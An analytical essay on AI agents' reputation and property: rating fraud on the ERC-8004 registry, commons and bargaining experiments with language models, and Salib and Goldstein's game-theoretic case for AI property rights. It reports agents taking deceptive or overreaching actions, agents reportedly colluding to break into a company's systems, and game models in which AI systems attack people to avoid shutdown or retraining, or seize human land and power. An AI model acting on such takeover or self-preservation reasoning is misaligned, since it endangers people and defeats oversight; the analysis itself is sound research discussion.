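| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
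| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts shared an original source of funds. Shared funding does not prove fraud, because one platform may fund accounts for many separate users. But the largest groups also reviewed one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers.

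Faking a reputation is easy. An agent's owner cannot rate it directly but can do so from a new account, and raters don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain average, so a cheat can ruin an honest rival as easily as it can promote itself. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, a single rating of 190 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

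The standard's designers knew about part of this problem. In an earlier revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, which required each agent to authorise its own reviewers, they acknowledged that fake reviewers could still inflate ratings. They left it to others to work out which reviewers to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that no system for doing so had yet emerged. The registry for independent checks might have helped, but the researchers found no confirmed version of it operating on the main networks.

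Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, and that reviewers put down a deposit they would lose if a dispute went against them. Tying ratings to payments would not be enough, because an agent could pay its own copies and get the money back, less a small fee. The paper therefore also recommends capping the combined influence of accounts with the same funder. Deposits would make lying more expensive, but somebody would have to judge the disputes. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a judge investigated each complaint before recording anything.

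Anyone can register, so cheats can discard a bad name as easily as they could on the internet when Friedman and Resnick wrote. They can also buy a good one, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, whereas a Maghribi trader could not sell his name. The identity also does not bind the agent to a particular AI model, which worried an AI developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread. A buyer could take over an identity with years of honest dealing behind it, connect it to a different system, and use its reputation for one large fraud.

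## AI agents in commons and market experiments

To study what AI agents do when they could gain by cheating, researchers have put them into small simulated societies, given them something to share or trade, and recorded who takes too much. These experiments test the behavior more directly than ratings on a ledger, which provide little evidence about it. Most of the agents are language models, neural networks that learn from text. The experimenter describes a situation in words, and the model replies with what it would do.

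### Sharing a fishery

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation of the kind of commons that Ostrom studied. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months.

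If each agent takes 10 tons of fish a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so the agents can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and they catch the last fish in the third. Each ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught over the year.

Two other versions replace the fish with grass on a pasture or clean water in a river. The researchers ran each model five times in each version, with instructions meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most models never did, and many destroyed it in the first month.

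Talking reduced overuse, as it had in Ostrom's experiments with people. When the researchers removed the monthly conversation for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%.

The models that failed seem to have failed more from poor foresight than from greed. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also survived longer. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took too much added four months to the average survival time.

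GovSim's agents could punish one another only with words. To test how a group would handle a greedy member, the researchers gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a pattern, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without the newcomer, though with so few runs some of the drop could be chance. The catches also became much less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a lot at first and then cut back after the others objected.

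*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version of the original experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every run, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month.

Other runs mixed different models in the same group. Groups with four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived one run in three, and with three or more, the lake collapsed almost at once. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek agent explained the danger. The better models sometimes caught less than their share to make up for the weaker model's mistakes and save the lake. But the agents differed in capability only in foresight and persuasion, since they all had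 the same power to take fish.

Another of their tests suggests that wording can matter as much as payoffs. The agents shared a house that was filling up with trash, and each had to decide how much to remove. The mathematics was the same as in the fishery, but eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with only three of the eleven in the fishery.

### Voting on laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and let the agents make laws. An agent writes a law as a short program, the simulation shows the other agents what the law would do, and the law takes effect if a majority votes for it. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and leaves the game permanently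 if its catch and savings can't cover that.

When the lake could feed everyone, 75% of the groups with laws completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without laws. Each condition had 40 runs, and the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Expelling one agent would have left enough for the other four. Across all versions of the game, 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a named member, but fewer than 2% of those passed.

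Self-interest explains part of this. An agent could write a general rule for expelling someone without knowing whom the rule would expel until it saw the simulation's preview. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the preview showed that the bill would expel another agent, and 3% of the time when it showed that the bill would expel its author.

Rehm then varied how voters saw a single law. When the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview showed no effects, 55% of votes were in favour. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them then described the expulsion in their own words. If more powerful agents voted the same way, they might refuse to take a particular person's property today but still approve a general rule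 that would take it later.

Starting with a reserve helped. In another set of runs of the harshest version, each group began with a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 per round for the whole game. The agents almost stopped proposing expulsions, and 11 of 40 groups survived, 10 of them with all five members. The other 29 failed despite starting with enough to cover the shortfall, because they still had to agree on how to use the treasury and avoid overfishing.

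As in Ostrom's laboratory, nobody can refuse a penalty, so the simulation itself acts as the sovereign.

### Choosing whether to allow punishment

Agents may not choose a system that can punish them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model choose between a group with sanctions and a group without over 15 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into its group's pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the members share it equally. In the group with sanctions, each member gets another 20 tokens, which it can keep or spend to reward or punish others. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

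If all seven agents are in one group, each token in the pot returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens is about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them all. But it loses 18 tokens if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. This takes only six tokens from the group in total, though each member would rather leave the punishing to the others.

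| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
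| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Reasoning didn't lead to free-riding in every case in the table. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never contributed 5 or fewer. Two of the worst results come from single runs, and all these models date from early 2025 or before. In Rehm's harshest fishery, letting the agents reason at length raised the share of groups that avoided starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but every one of those groups had expelled members. Reasoning may make a model more willing to act on the payoffs, which hurts a group when free-riding is profitable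 and helps it when it needs to expel a member.

Every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, whereas people in the human experiment on which this one was based did the opposite. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. Withholding a reward is a weaker threat than punishment because the cheat loses one token instead of three. The AI experiment also shuffled the agents' names each round, so no agent could build a reputation or avoid a known cheat.

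Even agents that do punish may not deter anyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people in a similar game and finds that allowing punishment slightly reduced the models' contributions. Some models punished the most generous players, which discourages generosity. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors instead. The models also showed almost no tendency to retaliate when punished.

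### Contracts that agents cannot break

Agents that can sign a binding contract don't need to punish one another afterwards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied such contracts in *Get It in Writing*, using agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by numerical rewards). One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it.

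Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. Each agent is then better off cooperating whatever the other does. It loses 1 instead of 1.5 if the other cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 2 if the other defects. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both agents gain by signing because without the contract they would both defect and lose 2 each instead of 1.

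Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the agents can see everything relevant and write sufficiently detailed contracts, and that only one agent can propose contracts. Under these assumptions, selfish agents always reach the highest possible total reward, provided no agent relies on threats it would not carry out. That outcome is no longer guaranteed if more than one agent can make proposals.

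The proposer can keep the whole gain from a contract. In the example, agent A could demand a payment of 1 for signing. Agent B would then lose 2, the same as without a contract, and A would lose nothing. If A could make B lose 5 whenever B refused to sign, A could demand 4. A binding contract keeps both agents from cheating on its terms, but a strong agent can still extort terms that favor it.

The researchers also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and clearing it earns nothing. A contract can make the other agents give some of their reward to the agent that clears the waste, for each piece removed. In another game, an ambulance can give reward to slower cars for staying out of its way. With the researchers' own training method, contracts produced more total reward than separate learning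 in every case except a two-agent harvest in which apples were so plentiful that the agents hardly interfered with each other.

They note that their system has "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the simulation transfers the reward automatically. Their result therefore concerns which contracts selfish agents would choose if they could bind themselves. It doesn't show that they would keep a promise they could break, such as one that no smart contract can enforce.

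### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

A more capable agent may get most of the gain even when every deal is voluntary. Researchers usually study this with invented goods. For example, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where agents search, negotiate and pay on behalf of imaginary customers and businesses.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a market for employees' real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude ask what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then spent a week bargaining on their behalf without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus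 market were real. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents, both as sellers and as buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20 average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

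The people who got worse deals barely noticed. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

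The experiment was a small pilot among volunteers at the company that makes both models, and the people who got worse prices may still have been better off than if they hadn't traded. The result still matters for enforcement because boycotts and bad ratings depend on victims knowing they did badly, and an agent that always took slightly more than its share might never provoke either. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results, so people could not easily make up for having a weaker model.

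The gap was much larger in the buyer–seller negotiations described in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025). Most models made nearly ten times as much profit as the older GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made about thirteen times as much.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that when models from the same family bargained in a supply chain, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller, largely by holding out longer. The two sides still reached efficient deals, so the inequality came from how they divided the gain. Differences in capability within a family shifted the division by about 17 percentage points, and differences in patience by about 40. Between models from different companies, the more capable one did not always do better.

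Models seem worse at using power that comes from their situation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave some agents a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, and gave others a poor alternative and little time. Human negotiators normally concede less from the stronger position, but the models often conceded more, and sellers in the weaker position still opened with very high prices. The theory of bargaining under threat assumes that a strong agent will use its advantage, which these models often failed to do, though more capable ones may learn to.

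### What prompted models can show

In these experiments, a prompt gives the model its situation and often its goal, and a small change to the prompt can alter the model's behavior. In Rehm's voting experiment, a single sentence could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a shared-resource game in which prompts made agents altruistic or selfish. Groups of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, survived longer when they were altruistic. Groups of smaller models often survived longer when they were selfish, and their altruists sometimes harvested so little that they starved. An agent with lasting goals of its own, good or bad, might be much harder to redirect with a prompt.

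These agents also have little future income to lose by cheating, which is the deterrent in the repeated-game models. A GovSim run lasts twelve simulated months, and the model has no use for the fish afterwards. If it cooperates, it may be imitating what people have written about sharing, or acting on training that rewarded helpfulness.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that agents can settle on the same behaviour without having a norm, so researchers also need to measure what the agents expect of one another. This distinction matters for property because one agent might leave its neighbour's holdings alone out of habit and another from fear of punishment, and nobody could tell them apart until punishment stopped working. *PAVE* (2026) reviews several studies of sanctions and elected leaders among AI agents and finds that none tested whether compliance would recover after enforcement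 was withdrawn partway through.

The experiments also exclude most of the ways a strong agent could harm others. No GovSim agent could steal another's catch, and Opus could not take the bike without Haiku's agreement. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents share and bargain under rules someone else enforces than of what they would do if they could ignore those rules.

Outside commons and market experiments, AI agents have sometimes ignored rules. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test worked together to break into an outside company's systems, according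 to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) introduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

An agent that oversteps only to finish a task has no reason to do so once the task is over. An agent with lasting goals would lose more from a bad reputation, but it could also gain much more by becoming too strong for anyone to punish.

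## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

An AI agent with lasting goals of its own would have reason to treat people as a threat. The law treats an AI system as property, so the company that owns it can delete it or retrain it to have different goals, and courts and police will take the company's side. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that this legal treatment pushes people and AI systems towards war. They think AI systems would be less dangerous if they could make contracts, own property and sue.

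The argument concerns AI systems of moderate power that have goals people don't share and can predict how people will react. People can switch off a weak system, and they pose no threat to a strong enough one. If a system's power falls between these extremes, neither side can be sure of winning a war.

### Why each side would attack

In the first of their games, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting AI systems down or changing their goals. For AI systems, it means taking power from people permanently. The AI systems' payoff comes first:

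| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

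The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes over the other side's resources, that war destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. They accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A company that shuts down a disobedient system gets the benefit but shares the danger of retaliation with everyone else the system might attack. The company therefore has a reason to shut systems down too readily, just as American settlers were too ready to fight when taxpayers paid for their wars. Threatening to punish the system won't deter it from attacking, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

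### Why protection from harm is not enough

The law could instead forbid companies to delete AI systems or change their goals, but still let companies put the systems to work almost all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's second game, people either exploit AI systems in this way or leave them alone, and the systems either obey or attack. If people exploit a system and it obeys, the system gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The system obeys because it would get only 1,000 by attacking, and people exploit it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

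This peace is odd because if people stopped exploiting the systems, the systems could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by obeying.

It is also fragile. The law must transfer more than 1,000 from people to the systems to make obedience worthwhile for the systems, but must leave people with more than 3,000, or people would do better not to exploit the systems at all. A transfer can meet both conditions if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

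Finally, the systems have little reason to trust the promise. People lose whatever the systems gain from this protection, so people are always tempted to withdraw it. If the systems are growing stronger, people also have a reason to attack early, before the systems become harder to defeat.

### How trade changes the game

A contract can make both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein model a sale as the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but add a court that awards damages. Damages cut the payoff from cheating a party that performs from 5 to 2 and raise the victim's payoff from 0 to 2, so each side does better by performing, whatever the other does.

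A court could enforce a deal in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but not a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because the winner might leave no court to enforce it. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, and both sides survive to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

An AI system would gain little from the right to make contracts alone. If it had no property rights, its owner could take everything it earned. If it could not sue for damage, its customers could threaten to destroy it unless it worked on their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it prosecuted. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, since a debtor's arrest could leave them unpaid.

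Companies already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the further rights to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on voting.

In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Salib why reputation couldn't serve the same purpose without new laws. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly. It also does little for a system whose owner can legally empty its wallet.

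The figure of 1,667 trades understates how hard peace is to sustain because it ignores discounting. With discounting, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only of agents that patient.

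Whether peace is better than a surprise attack therefore depends on how often the two sides trade. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, trading once a day is worth about 10,400 in total, which makes peace the better choice. Trading once a week is worth only about 1,500, so a surprise attack is better.

The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter how long it has already traded, as if attacking wiped out its earlier profits. If an agent kept those profits after attacking, only future trade would give it a reason not to attack. It would stay peaceful only if it always expected at least 1,667 more trades, even without discounting.

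### Courts and the value of further trade

Under this arrangement, courts make each side perform individual contracts, and the prospect of further trade discourages both sides from going to war.

Courts can enforce contract and property rights against AI systems while people hold the greater force. If an AI system ignores a judgment, officers can seize its money or switch off its hardware. Once AI systems are stronger than the officers, a system will obey only if it would lose more in trade by disobeying than it would save, so the value of trade would have to prevent theft as well as war. A human court would then be like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, who could identify a cheat but not force him to pay.

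Using the threat of lost trade to deter attacks is harder than Salib and Goldstein's model suggests, because they treat all people as one player, so any attack ends all trade. A real AI system could rob one person and keep trading with everyone else. Like a medieval ruler who cheated a single merchant, it would lose very little unless the others stopped trading too.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, both sides attacking is an equilibrium. If future trade is worth 5,001, keeping the peace is an agent's better choice only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other side will do the same. If trade is worth 10,400, it needs to be only about 16% sure.

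Salib and Goldstein think the law could give both sides a reason to expect peace. They favour granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because people would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be better evidence of people's intentions than a promise.

### Why a stronger AI system might still hire people

This assumes that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems become better at every job. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charges $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice does by preparing them.

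Suppose, for example, that an AI system is short of computing time and that an hour of it produces research worth 10 to the system. Looking after a group of servers would take the system an hour of computing time, while a person would need all day. The system still gains by paying the person anything less than 10 to do the job.

As the system improves, the most it will pay depends on what it improves at:

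- If it becomes ten times better at research only, an hour is worth 100, and it will pay up to 100.
- If it becomes ten times better at both jobs, it will still pay up to 10.
- If it becomes ten times better at looking after servers only, the job takes six minutes, and it will pay at most 1.

Salib and Goldstein write that, in general, more powerful AI systems have more to gain from hiring people. In this example, that is true only if a system improves faster at its own work than at the work it hires people to do.

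Salib accepted in the interview with Filan that comparative advantage is compatible with wages below subsistence. For example, someone who needs 4 a day cannot survive on a daily wage of 1. Salib also agreed that trade could stop if explaining a job to a person cost more than the work was worth.

### When taking pays better than trading

Comparative advantage gives an AI system a reason to hire a person instead of using its own computing time for the same job, but no reason to leave the person's land alone. Trade protects a weak owner only while the strong agent gains at least as much from the owner's work as it would from seizing the owner's holdings and having a replacement use them, after subtracting the expense of the seizure.

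Suppose that the person who looks after the servers lives on a plot of land that supplies his food and power. His work is worth 10 a day to the AI system. If the system took the plot, he could no longer live or work, but it could put machines there. Spread over time, taking the plot would cost the system 1 a day. If v is the value of his work, w is his wage, y is what the machines would produce and k is the cost of taking the plot, he is safe while

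v − w ≥ y − k.

| Machines' daily output on the plot (y) | System's daily gain from taking it (y − k) | Highest wage at which he is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 13 | None |

In the last row, the system takes the plot even if he offers to work for nothing. Better machines have made the land worth more to the system than his work, even though he is as good at his job as before and still has a comparative advantage in it.

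Salib and Goldstein recognise a version of this problem. If AI systems are short of energy, people use up what the systems want. The systems would then do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If computer chips are scarce instead, the systems could pay people in energy, because people don't need advanced chips to live. Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful system might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

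But a system that is short of chips will have reason to build more chip factories, which also need land and power. People would be safe only if the system gained more from their labour than from using their land and power to make chips, after subtracting the cost of taking that land and power.

### How long people would stay worth hiring

AI systems might also keep buying human labour for reasons other than comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people may remain better for some time at delicate physical work and at jobs with little training data. AI systems might also come to prefer that people do certain things. When machines make most goods cheap, the work that still needs people can become a larger share of the economy.

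They expect that AI systems will eventually be better than people at every task. Trade could in theory still continue indefinitely after that, as long as AI systems are short of some resource that they have valuable uses for and people don't need. People could also sell their land and other resources, but that would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace only until the sales were complete.

Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade reduces violence. It found less religious conflict where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In a more unequal example, Salib told Filan that the United States buys Guatemala's coffee even though it could easily seize the country's resources. But other countries and American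 voters may account for some of Guatemala's safety. Also, neither side in any of these cases could cheaply replace the other with machines.

Trade can stop protecting against attack long before human labour loses its value. If both sides know the date of the last worthwhile trade, an AI system would, ignoring discounting, prefer to attack once fewer than 1,667 trades remained. Anticipating this, each side would have reason to attack earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the present, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Salib conceded that a predictable end in the near future would bring the conflict forward to now.

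Peace therefore depends on both sides thinking that trade might continue indefinitely. Filan pointed out that this seems to be a reason not to find out whether it will. Salib thought that, on balance, people should still try to find out, because they could then use the law to steer towards a future in which trade lasts. Assadi's argument from precedent, discussed in the next section, does not depend on human labour keeping its value.

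### Whether rights would make AI systems too strong

An AI system that can own property can buy computing power, weapons and political influence. The rights meant to keep the peace might therefore give it the means to stop depending on people.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make a difference only to systems of moderate power, because people could still control a weak system, and a very strong one would attack with or without rights. They consider war with moderately powerful systems practically certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They accept that the delay could be harmful if a system used the time to become unbeatable.

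Whether the delay is worth the danger depends on how likely peace is to last. Suppose people have a 50% chance of surviving a war fought now and a 5% chance of surviving a later one. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves people's chances as long as lasting peace is more than about 47% likely. If there is instead an even chance of avoiding war without rights, perhaps because engineers would find a way to control the systems, lasting peace would have to be more than about 74% likely. The model leaves out this possibility, so it may overstate the case for rights.

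Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to record how they use computing power. A system with money and contracts has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Courts would base the fines on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

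These duties could keep the systems from becoming too strong for the courts to punish, but only if people detected violations in time. A system that had secretly become that strong could ignore the fine.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest reducing what an AI system would gain by attacking people, for example with an off-switch that works only some of the time or a device that would wreck the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. In the last row of the table, raising the daily cost of taking the plot from 1 to 5 would reduce the system's gain to 9, and the owner would again be safe at a wage of up to 1.

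Some experts worry that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could allow both the rights and the switch by balancing AI rights against human safety and giving AI systems due process. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override AI rights anyway after a failed takeover. The prospect of an override may reassure people, but the easier it is for people to withdraw the rights, the less reason AI systems have to rely on them.

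*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving each AI system a firmer guarantee, an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computing resources it needs to exist. This right would give a system less reason to fear people. It would also stop courts from confiscating those resources as a punishment, even if the system was using them to prepare an attack.

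## Would AI agents spare human property to protect their own?

If trade in human labour is all that protects people, they lose that protection once AI systems no longer want to hire them. The argument from precedent is meant to work even then, because each strong agent would still fear being robbed next. People could live off land and shares without working, and AI agents would leave that property alone to keep their own safe.

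### Short people, tall people and retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in a 1994 essay about uploads (digital copies of human minds). He asked what would happen if short people killed all the tall people tonight. They might succeed if they acted together, but they know that blond people could be killed next week.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson applied the idea to robots by asking why working people don't get rid of retirees, who produce nothing. Organising the attack would take a lot of resources, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. One attack would also make the next easier to organise, so each attacker would have more reason to expect to be a victim later.

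Hanson thought a group is safer when it is mixed in with everyone else, because its members hear of plots against it early and can retaliate or suggest a different victim. Their friends and trading partners also lose if they disappear. He therefore wanted uploads to work, lend and trade through the same institutions as other people, and warned against treating them as property. His reassurance about robots similarly depends on their staying integrated in society, gaining power gradually, and keeping the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

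Retirees have one protection that people would lack among AI agents. Most workers expect to retire, but no AI agent expects to become human.

Fear of punishment could also deter robbery, in addition to the fear of being robbed next. On one account of law, a large group of agents commits itself to siding with the victim of any robbery, so a robber faces the combined strength of all the others. This can protect even a helpless agent, as long as the agents that hold most of the power keep the commitment. The protection fails if they form a new coalition against the weak. Such a coalition is normally hard to organize, because an agent that proposes it must reveal the plan to others that may punish it for doing so.

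### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi bases the argument on the harm that insecure property does to an economy. The main example in his essay, last edited in January 2026, is Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they refrain from seizing Alaska's wealth partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because seizing it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

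If $1 trillion were divided among the other 340 million or so Americans, each would get about $3,000. Even a small added risk to their own homes and savings would outweigh that gain.

Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, to show how much damage a general seizure can do. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot account for the whole collapse. A more basic problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who ran the farms and factories. In the future that Assadi describes, AI agents would do all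 the work, so robbing people would stop production only if it frightened the agents.

Filan raises this objection in the interview. He adds that Alaskans could fight back, and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AI agents might not see people as similar to themselves.

Assadi answers that respect for property does not come from human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically oblige a skilled hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, ostracise or even murder him if he refuses. Strong property rights came later, with large economies that needed them. If that is right, AI agents without human instincts could still have a reason to respect property. But that reason would apply to the owners their economy depended on, who might not include people.

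### What a seizure would be worth

Neither Hanson nor Assadi calculates how much fear the argument requires. The calculation below is not theirs, and it is only an illustration.

Suppose that people hold a share h of all wealth and that many equal AI agents hold the rest, W each. If the AIs seize everything people own and divide it equally, each gains h/(1 − h) × W. Let q be the resulting increase in an AI's risk of later losing its own holdings, and let L be the output it loses because other agents work and invest less. Seizure pays when

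h/(1 − h) × W > qW + L.

Leaving L aside, if people hold 1% of all wealth, seizing it would add about 1% to each AI's own, so an added risk of just over 1% that it later loses its existing holdings is enough to deter it. If people hold more than half, each AI would gain more than it already has, so even the certainty of losing its existing holdings later could not deter it.

This assumes no one can later take the loot, as though the AI spent it at once. If a later robber would take the loot too, the AI expects to end up with (1 − q) × W/(1 − h). That is more than W whenever q is less than h, so the added risk needed to deter a seizure equals h, people's share of wealth.

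| People's share of wealth | Added risk needed to deter, if the loot is safe | Added risk needed to deter, if the loot is at risk too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 30% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | No risk is enough | 70% |

This argument implies that people are safer when they own little. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property because they will earn more and invest what they earn. The dangerous period would come earlier, if AI systems grew strong enough to seize people's property while people still owned a large share of the total.

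Lost output could matter more than the fear of robbery. Suppose an AI has wealth of 100, which earns it 5 a year. If people own 1% of everything, the AI would gain about 1 from seizing their property along with other agents. But if the seizure frightened other agents into working and investing less, and the AI's income fell by one-fifth for one year, it would lose everything it had gained.

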